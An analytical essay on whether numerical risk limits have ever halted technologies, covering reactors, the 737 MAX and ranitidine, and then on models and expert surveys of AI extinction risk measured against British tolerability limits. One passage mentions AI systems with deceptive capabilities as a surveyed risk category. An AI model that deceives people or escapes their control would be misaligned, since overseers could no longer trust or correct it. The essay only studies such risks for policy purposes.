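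The NRC later calculated that the plant had a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before workers found the cavity in the lid, about 30 times the highest total implied by the 2001 slides. The later figure also covers faulty pumps and a problem with the system that recirculates cooling water, so it does not measure the earlier error exactly. Even an automatic limit might not have closed the plant in 2001, because the staff were assessing cracked tubes and did not know about the cavity.

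The NRC has sometimes refused a request because of a numerical risk estimate. Duke Energy once asked for two more years to meet a fire-safety deadline. The agency refused because the added core damage frequency was about four times the most it would accept even at a very safe plant, according to EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a set of unsigned slides. If the slides are accurate, the NRC used the estimate to deny Duke more time, not to decide whether a reactor could run.

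### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. In a risk assessment completed on 3 December, the agency predicted that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the system, according to FlightGlobal.

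The FAA did not ground the aircraft. No rule required it to do so at a set number of predicted crashes, and officials expected the new instructions to control the risk while Boeing changed the software. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told congressmen that the crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

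The estimate of 15 crashes assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and, according to Good Morning America, covered about 45 years. That is one crash for every 320 aircraft. If each flies for 30 years, the yearly risk is about 1 in 9,600 per aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service in early 2019, so the expected rate was about 0.04 crashes a year, or a 1% chance of a crash in the 14 weeks between the assessment and the second accident. An official who looked only at those weeks could have thought there was time to wait, even though 15 crashes sounds like an obvious reason to stop flying.

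The second crash suggests that the estimate was too low, although one event cannot prove it. The estimate depended heavily on how well pilots would respond. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigators found that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test, a result he called "catastrophic", and that Boeing did not tell the FAA about it.

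The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and many other countries had done so. It cited evidence from the crash site and satellite data showing similarities between the two flights, rather than a new probability. The case meets only the first condition, because a number existed but no limit applied to it, and the halt followed a second accident.

### The Ikata reactor and Mount Aso

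In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court ordered Shikoku Electric to keep its Ikata 3 reactor shut until the end of September 2018 because of the danger from Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away. An enormous eruption of Aso about 90,000 years ago sent out flows of hot gas and ash that may have reached the reactor site.

Japan's nuclear regulator had issued a guide for such cases. The operator first had to show that an eruption during the plant's life was sufficiently unlikely. If it could not, it had to assume one as large as the volcano's largest past eruption. If flows from that eruption could reach the plant, the site was unsuitable. The guide gave no figure for "sufficiently unlikely".

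Eruptions of that size happen somewhere in Japan about once in 10,000 years, which implies a chance of roughly 0.4% over 40 years. The chance for Aso alone is lower. The judges recognised that society generally tolerates a danger this rare, but held that the guide made no exception for it. Scientists could not predict Aso's behaviour decades ahead, so the company could not show what the guide required.

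The uncertainty about Aso was enough to keep the plant shut because the operator had the burden of proof. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had to justify a shutdown order, and similar uncertainty helped the plant stay open.

In March 2018 the regulator said it considered the risk of such eruptions acceptable unless there was evidence that one was approaching. Another panel of the same court lifted the injunction that September, days before it would have expired. It relied on the low probability of a catastrophic eruption and on society's acceptance of that risk. The two panels differed on whether the guide allowed a very small chance of an eruption to be ignored. Neither had new evidence that changed that chance by much.

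### Arthur Compton's three in a million

The physicist Arthur Compton is often said to have set a probability limit for the first atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air, which might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who led the research.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. The result was slightly lower, so the work continued. If this is accurate, Compton set a limit in advance and was ready to abandon an entire technology if the risk exceeded it.

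The evidence for the figure is weak. Buck published the story 17 years after the discussion, and no known document from the project contains the number. Compton had described the same episode in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), without mentioning a number. He wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. That standard requires near-certainty, so it resembles a strong precautionary test more than a risk limit.

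The physics does not yield a probability of three in a million either. Hans Bethe, who checked Teller's idea in 1942, quickly found mistakes in it. He later rejected Buck's account and maintained that the reaction was impossible. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. This comparison gives a margin of safety, not a probability. The three still recommended further work because the experimental data were poor.

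Buck may have misunderstood a remark about how small a risk Compton would have accepted, or Compton may have supplied the figure himself years later. In either case, the figure was his personal limit rather than a rule, and it did not lead to a prohibition.

### Medicines and other possible counterexamples

These cases suggest that stated probabilities have led to halts of sites, uses and single flights, but never of a whole technology. The best example of one leading to the removal of an entire product is a drug.

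Ranitidine, sold as Zantac, was a common treatment for heartburn. In 2019 tests found that some of it contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The FDA already used a limit of 96 nanograms of NDMA a day, a dose that would add about 1 in 100,000 to the cancer risk of someone who took it daily for 70 years. In April 2020 the agency asked companies to withdraw every ranitidine product from the US market, because NDMA could build up in the drug during storage and exceed the limit.

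This case comes close to meeting all four conditions. The limit was in place before the decision, and a lower test result would probably have affected what the FDA decided. When the agency found NDMA in the diabetes drug metformin in 2020, it sought recalls only of products above the limit. But it requested the withdrawal of ranitidine rather than ordering it. Many of the ranitidine samples it tested were also below the limit, so the decision depended partly on how much NDMA levels might rise if the drug was stored somewhere warm. Patients could switch to similar drugs such as famotidine, which made the withdrawal easier.

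The oral polio vaccine is another partial counterexample. By the 1990s it was causing about eight cases of paralysis a year in the United States, roughly one for every 2.4 million doses, while the natural disease had disappeared there. Officials recommended switching entirely to an injected vaccine from 2000. The estimated risk was the main reason, but no rule had set a limit on that risk. Officials compared the oral vaccine with the safer injected one, and the same risk had been worth taking when polio was common.

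The 2024 asbestos ban is harder to classify. The EPA might have allowed some uses of chrysotile if its risk estimates had been much lower, but its benchmarks are only guides, so under a strict reading the ban does not meet the second condition.

A risk limit seldom removes a whole technology because it applies to each plant, flight or product separately, and one that exceeds the limit can usually be redesigned, moved or given safeguards until it complies. To ban the entire class, a regulator would have to find that even the safest possible version exceeded the limit. In the Netherlands, for example, unsafe LPG stations closed, but others kept selling the fuel.

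The hypothesis therefore still stands, with ranitidine added to the list of things halted because of a number. The evidence for it is limited. The comparison covers prominent cases in chemicals, crops, reactors, aircraft, rockets, medicines and land-use planning, mostly in the United States and Europe, and is not a systematic survey of regulators' decisions. It leaves out dams, medical devices and most countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Counterexamples are also easy to miss, because a company that expects to fail a risk limit may drop its project before applying for approval, leaving no refusal to find.

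| Case | Number stated first | Limit in a rule | Halt followed | Lower number would have mattered | Did the number decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch LPG stations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starship SN8, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Permission refused, but it flew | Yes | Yes, for the refusal |
| Ranitidine, 2020 | Yes | Yes, for NDMA | Yes, at the FDA's request | Probably | Largely |
| US oral polio vaccine, 2000 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
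| Davis-Besse, 2001 | Yes, as a wide range | Guideline only | No | Does not apply | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Yes | No | Only after a second crash | Does not apply | No |
| Ikata, 2017 | None for the site | Yes, but without a number | Yes, for a time | Unclear | No |
| First atomic bomb | Doubtful | No | No | Does not apply | No |
| Orange No. 17 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Benzene at work, 1987 | Yes | Only rough markers | Stricter exposure limit, not a ban | Probably | Partly |
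| Asbestos, 1989 | Yes | No | Yes, but a court struck most of it down | Possibly | No |
| Asbestos, 2024 | Yes | Benchmarks used as guides | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| EU halt on crop approvals, 1998–2004 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2011 | No new estimate | No | Yes | No | No |

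## Whether a small chance of catastrophe changes the test

Under the break-even formula, the probability needed to justify a ban shrinks as the possible loss grows, and for human extinction it is close to zero. Regulators have also relied on learning from accidents such as Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Some philosophers and economists therefore argue that irreversible catastrophes need a separate threshold.

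### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities, so regulators can use it when they have none.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes a 2006 example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities would sensibly choose B, because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein observes that knowing the probabilities could reverse the choice. If A carried a 1 in 10 million chance of being shot dead, and the person valued their life at $10 million, the expected cost of that risk would be only $1.

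Gardiner does not recommend maximin for every decision. He adopts three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The risky option could lead to an outcome that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster, another philosopher, reports that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on this requirement.

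CFC spray cans came close to meeting these conditions in the 1970s. Damage to the ozone layer was a credible and very serious threat, nobody could measure its probability well, and people lost little by switching to pumps. Advanced AI may also pose a credible and very serious threat whose probability nobody can measure well, but many people care a great deal about its possible benefits, such as new medicines. Someone could still argue that life without such AI is good enough, though a patient with an incurable disease may find that less convincing than a healthy 30-year-old would.

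In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein, already a critic of strong precaution, called the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but defended it in some circumstances. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour removing the worst outcome, because that outcome is fairly likely or is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. Maximin may also make sense when very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, or when nobody can assign probabilities.

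Even then, Sunstein sees a problem with maximin if removing the worst outcome is very costly, creates new dangers or gives up enormous benefits, including unlikely ones he calls "miracles". If AI has an unknown chance of killing everyone and an unknown chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, allowing and prohibiting it have equally bad worst outcomes, so maximin favors neither.

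Gardiner's version also has critics who accept precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than his single principle. For example, a ship's captain in fog can slow down, post a lookout or change course, rather than choosing between full speed and staying in port.

### Repeated risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case on the fact that people who keep taking a small risk of ruin will almost certainly suffer it eventually. They define ruin as a loss from which no recovery is possible, such as a gambler losing their whole fortune or a species dying out.

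If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

The arithmetic is correct if every risk is the same size. But if each risk is half the previous one, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total can never exceed 1 in 5,000. Also, a regulator making a single decision faces only that decision's risk. Taleb and colleagues reply that anyone who accepts one such risk as reasonable has the same reason to accept the next.

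That reply supports a limit on total risk. To keep the chance of ruin below 1% over 1,000 decisions, a society could accept a risk of about 1 in 100,000 from each decision, which is a very strict limit but not zero.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever and therefore does infinite harm. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This argument works only if the alternative carries no risk of ruin. If a technology and a ban on it both leave some chance of extinction, both have infinite expected harm, and the calculation cannot be used to rank them, even if one chance is a million times larger than the other.

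"The Precautionary Principle," a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, limits the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. Small-scale nuclear power falls outside it, because a reactor accident does its damage in one region and engineers have studied the risks extensively. The paper recommends cost-benefit analysis for such reactors, but would apply the principle if nuclear power grew large enough to threaten more than local harm.

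They apply the principle to GM crops because the crops can breed with wild plants, farmers grow the same varieties over huge areas, and billions of people eat them. They argue that in traditional breeding a harmful variety dies out locally before it spreads, and that genetic engineering skips this long test. They dismiss the claim that GM crops are needed to prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

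The application to crops is much weaker than the general argument. Taleb and colleagues show how a gene or a farming practice could spread, but not how it would lead to irreversible global ruin. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would correctly answer that years without a disaster do not rule out a rare one, but this is true of any new crop, GM or not.

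Conventional crops can also fail on a large scale. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop, because most of the plants shared a trait that conventional breeders had introduced. This supports the warning about growing a single variety everywhere. It also shows that mistakes in modern breeding can spread beyond one place. But a widespread failure need not be permanent, since farmers switched to other seed within a few years.

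### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. This happens when the probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size grows.

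Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of damage above $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage above $10 trillion, and so on, with the chance falling smoothly in between. Damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion then adds about $23 billion to the expected loss, and so does damage between $10 trillion and $100 trillion. The total keeps growing as long as the analyst includes larger disasters. If the chance instead fell a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in damage, the total would level off at about $20 billion.

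People cannot lose more than everything they have, but the expected loss in Weitzman's model can still be infinite because an extra dollar becomes more and more valuable as people approach having nothing. He called this the "dismal theorem". An analyst has to cap the loss to get a finite answer, which can then depend heavily on the cap. In the example above, a cap of $1,000 trillion gives an expected loss of about $69 billion, and raising the cap a thousandfold doubles the expected loss.

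William Nordhaus, who developed one of the main economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. If a total loss is treated as very bad but finite, the expected loss is finite too. Without such a limit, people would give up almost everything to avoid a minute risk, which they do not do. Governments can also cut emissions faster if warming turns out to be worse than expected.

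Nordhaus's points defeat the claim that the expected loss must be infinite. But Weitzman's practical warning still holds, because an analyst who ignores extreme outcomes or picks a low cap without justification may get the wrong answer. The possibility of changing course is also less reassuring for a sudden disaster than for slow warming. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science still has no agreed method for catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify.

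### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies cost-benefit reasoning to AI. He avoids Weitzman's infinities by treating extinction as a finite loss, made up of the value of the remaining lives of everyone alive and, to the extent that the model includes them, the value of later generations.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in recent US history, but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. It should continue as long as

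value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. In Jones's model, with a yearly extinction risk of 1%, society should use the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times average consumption, so it should start. That multiple rises as people get richer, and society should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

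How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right-hand side would be 5 and society should never run the AI.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than it does under logarithmic utility. They measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. At a coefficient of 2, society would run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%. At 3, it would stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

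In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time extinction risk when it adopts AI. He assumes a 1% annual discount rate after allowing for births, and a 1% annual death rate without AI, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate and one that immediately makes consumption infinite. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

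| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower rows because wellbeing has a ceiling there. At a coefficient of 2, the average American today is at 6 on a scale that stops at 7, so infinite consumption could justify at most a 1 in 7 risk, about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same improvement, which halves the figure to 7.1%.

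The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer lives. A person who might live for 200 years instead of 100 gains years of life, the same thing extinction would take away. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate is enough to justify a 25% risk of extinction even if AI adds nothing to consumption.

The model therefore does not give a single acceptable risk for AI. At a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI doubles life expectancy, but whether it will is unknown. Jones describes his yearly extinction risks as "completely made up". In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and treating it that way would lower the acceptable risk. The model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

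### Adopting AI more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about the dangers of a technology as it spreads. They find that the society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

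Suppose a technology would bring $100 billion in its first year if every industry used it, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $2 trillion. Full adoption has an expected first-year loss of $100 billion, because the expected damage is $200 billion. If a tenth of the economy tries it for a year, and benefits and damage shrink in proportion, the expected loss is $10 billion. The trial saves an expected $90 billion if it reliably reveals the flaw. If the technology were twice as productive and twice as damaging, the trial would save $180 billion.

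Companies tend to adopt new technologies too quickly because they don't bear all the damage those technologies cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every industry helps but usually does not fully solve this problem. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors might work best.

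These results support a staged rollout more than a ban, but they depend on the damage staying roughly proportional to use. If the first sufficiently powerful system could cause a global catastrophe on its own, limiting it to a few industries would not make a trial safe. Society would have to learn about the danger before releasing the system.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent years warning about extinction from AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today might benefit from accepting a high risk. He compares developing superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing.

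His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with an extinction risk *x* raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and so x < 97%.

At the 97% limit, everyone would probably die at once, but a 3% chance of an extremely long life would keep the average above 40 years. Few people would take that gamble. If the value of a lifespan grew with the square root of its length, the limit would fall to 83%. If people discounted future years at 3%, it would fall to about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33% even without discounting.

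Bostrom then lets society wait while researchers make AI safer. In the basic version of this model, without discounting, his formula means that society should launch once the extinction risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table applies the formula to three rates of progress.

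| Fall in AI risk per year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Slow progress on safety is a reason to launch at a higher risk, because people die of other causes while they wait and gain little safety in return. Adding a discount rate usually lengthens the wait, and expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

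In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim that his calculation settles policy. In the discussion under an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered. The paper counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

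### One calculation with two moral premises

That omission can change the answer more than any of the medical assumptions. Suppose society can launch a superintelligence now or wait until a safe version exists. The wait would be too long for anyone alive today to benefit, but later generations would have the technology either way. Assume also that eight billion people are alive today and each has 40 years left.

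If we count only people now alive, waiting gives them 320 billion years of life. If a successful launch extends their remaining lives to 60 years, it gives them 480 billion. The break-even risk is 1 − 320/480, or 33%.

Counting future generations lowers the break-even risk. Suppose humanity would survive for another million years with eight billion people alive at any time. That would add 8,000 trillion years of life to the loss from extinction. Launching now still gains only 160 billion years of life, so the break-even risk is about 160 billion divided by 8,000 trillion, or 1 in 50,000.

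The table repeats the calculation with Bostrom's much longer lifespan and with a shorter future for humanity.

| Who counts | Success gives people alive today 60 years | Success gives them 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 33% | 97% |
| Everyone for the next 10,000 years | 0.2% | 12% |
| Everyone for the next million years | 0.002% | 0.14% |

Replacing 60 years with 1,400 changes the threshold by a factor of three in the first row and about 70 in the last. Going from the first row to the last changes it by a factor of at least 700. Two people could therefore agree on every medical and technical fact and still disagree about whether a 5% risk is acceptable. The moral premise matters less if humanity has a shorter future or if future life is discounted. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a million years of future life counts for about as much as 33 years at full weight. In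 the second row, the medical assumption also makes a large difference.

This argument supports waiting for a safe version of the technology but not banning it forever, because a permanent ban would deny its benefits to future generations too. Jones imagines a world with a fixed number of births, where AI would double everyone's lifespan. If future years count in full, accepting a risk of up to 50% maximises expected total years of life. The limit is also 50% if only people now alive count and their remaining lives double from 40 to 80 years. Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk only if they can get much the same benefits later.

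### The risks of delay

Delaying advanced AI carries its own risk, because something else could cause human extinction in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder compares the one-off risk of launching advanced AI with the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. In this model, society should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work reduces the launch risk by more than that year's risk of extinction from other causes.

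Suppose other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and each year of safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth. If the AI risk is 5%, waiting another year removes 0.5 percentage points of it and adds 0.1 points of risk from other dangers, so waiting is worthwhile. The two amounts become equal when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

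A badly designed pause could create new dangers. Bostrom lists many, including that research could move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, and that computing power could build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump when development resumes. Governments might also create oppressive powers to enforce a pause, or never lift it. He considers a pause safest when a leading company uses part of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

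These concerns are reasonable, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. Someone who rejects a ban because the danger from AI is speculative cannot treat the dangers of a pause as established. Some of these dangers depend on how governments write the rules. An end date, inspections and hardware limits would address several of them, though the last two also require stronger enforcement.

### Tiny probabilities

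If future generations count in full, even tiny risks become important. A one in a trillion chance of losing 8,000 trillion years of life is an expected loss of 8,000 years, the same as 200 people losing 40 years each. By this reasoning, a regulator should ban a medical device that saves 100 lives if someone claims that it has a one in a trillion chance of causing human extinction. Nobody could show that the probability was lower, and someone could also claim that the ban carries the same risk.

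To prevent this, Gardiner requires that the threat be realistic, and Taleb and colleagues refer to "genuine" risks. Neither specifies when a threat counts as realistic. Probability cannot be the only test, because an estimate of one in a million may rest on well-understood physics, while an estimate of 1% may be a guess.

Checking how a technology could cause a catastrophe is more useful than guessing the probability. For example, the energy comparison for the atomic bomb gave physicists a better reason to continue than a guess that the chance of igniting the air was small. Regulators could dismiss the claim about the medical device if nobody can describe a credible way for it to cause extinction.

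Researchers have proposed ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and many experts put the chance at several percent or more. Those estimates may be wrong, but the case for taking the danger seriously does not depend on multiplying an enormous loss by a one-in-a-trillion chance.

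## Whether the risk from AI can be measured against a limit

To apply a risk limit to AI, a regulator would need an estimate of the risk to compare with the limit. Analysts calculate a nuclear reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but most published estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI come from asking people how likely they think it is.

### The 2026 expert survey

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

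The survey covered 24 categories of risk, such as fraud, false information and AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the categories they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

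Without new safeguards from governments and companies, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), and for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With cost-effective safeguards, both figures fell to about 12%, but no category fell below 5%.

These percentages cannot be added to get a total risk, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the top two categories. If 18 categories each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. That chance would be far lower if the same few events accounted for most of the risk in every category. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined risk, and they warn readers not to infer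 that it is high.

The financial definition of a catastrophe is also much easier to meet than the one based on deaths. The financial threshold is $100 billion, about the damage one severe hurricane can cause. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times that threshold. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking of financial losses, and the averages do not separate financial disasters from deadly ones.

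The choice of experts may have raised the figures too. Some volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated their own specialities, which they may consider especially dangerous. They disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and a few very high answers can pull up an average. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

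### Lower estimates

"Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, have given lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the tournament's AI experts. Saeri and colleagues report forecasting-tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But the 2022 tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least about 800 million people, so the different definitions explain part of the gap.

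Discussion has done little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 22 people who disagreed about AI debated the subject for several weeks. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

AI researchers as a whole fall between these groups. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future within 100 years, the researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A minority of high answers pulled the mean well above the median, and high answers could have the same effect on the Delphi study's average, which is also a mean.

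Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Superforecasters have the better general record, but they underestimated progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' predictions about AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because a system can be good at mathematics without being likely to kill people.

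### Setting the estimates beside the British limit

If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, each person would face a risk of about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The table converts the other estimates in the same way, assuming that each event would kill everyone and that the risk is spread evenly over the period.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Average risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
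|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 times as high |
| Worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 345 | 29 times as high |
| AI researchers in Grace and colleagues (median) | 5% in 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times as high |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times as high |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Half as high |
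| Sceptical group in Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | A sixth as high |

Some of these conversions overstate the risk of death, since people could survive a permanent loss of control. Spreading the risk evenly over time can also hide a dangerous period. If the whole 3% fell within one decade, the risk in those years would be about 0.3% a year, or 30 times the limit.

The groups therefore disagree about whether AI exceeds the British limit. But every figure in the table is above 1 in a million a year, the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable, and even the sceptics' estimate is about 16 times that level. So a regulator could hold AI companies to the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable without deciding whether the sceptics or the worried experts are right.

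The British limit also applies to one plant at a time, whereas these estimates cover every AI company. If five companies contributed equally to a risk of 1% a year, each company's share would be about 0.2%, which is still 20 times the limit. If the total risk were instead the tournament experts' 3% by 2100, each share would be slightly below the limit.

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and MIT Sloan calls the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds" in its summary of the study. Whether the risk to an individual exceeds such a threshold depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed one million of the world's eight billion people, the average person's risk of dying in it would be about 2.6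 in a million a year, roughly a fortieth of the British limit.

The claim is much stronger for limits on accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 a year. A 2.1% yearly chance of a million deaths is about 200 times that probability, and the event would kill 1,000 times as many people. Neither comparison applies to a financial loss of $100 billion, because both limits concern deaths.

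### Comparing opinions with engineering estimates

Reactor estimates also depend on judgement, and the accident record suggests that some of them were too low. They differ from AI estimates mainly in having parts that other people can check. If engineers put a pump's chance of failing at 1 in 100, a critic can look up how often such pumps have failed and recalculate the reactor's risk. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% may have good reasons, but there is usually no calculation for a critic to correct.

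Opinions are still useful for rough comparisons. An estimate of 10% in ten years would have to be about 100 times too high for the true risk to meet the British limit. The true risk would exceed the limit if the superforecasters' estimate were too low by a factor of only slightly more than two. Neither estimate is precise enough to decide a case near the limit.

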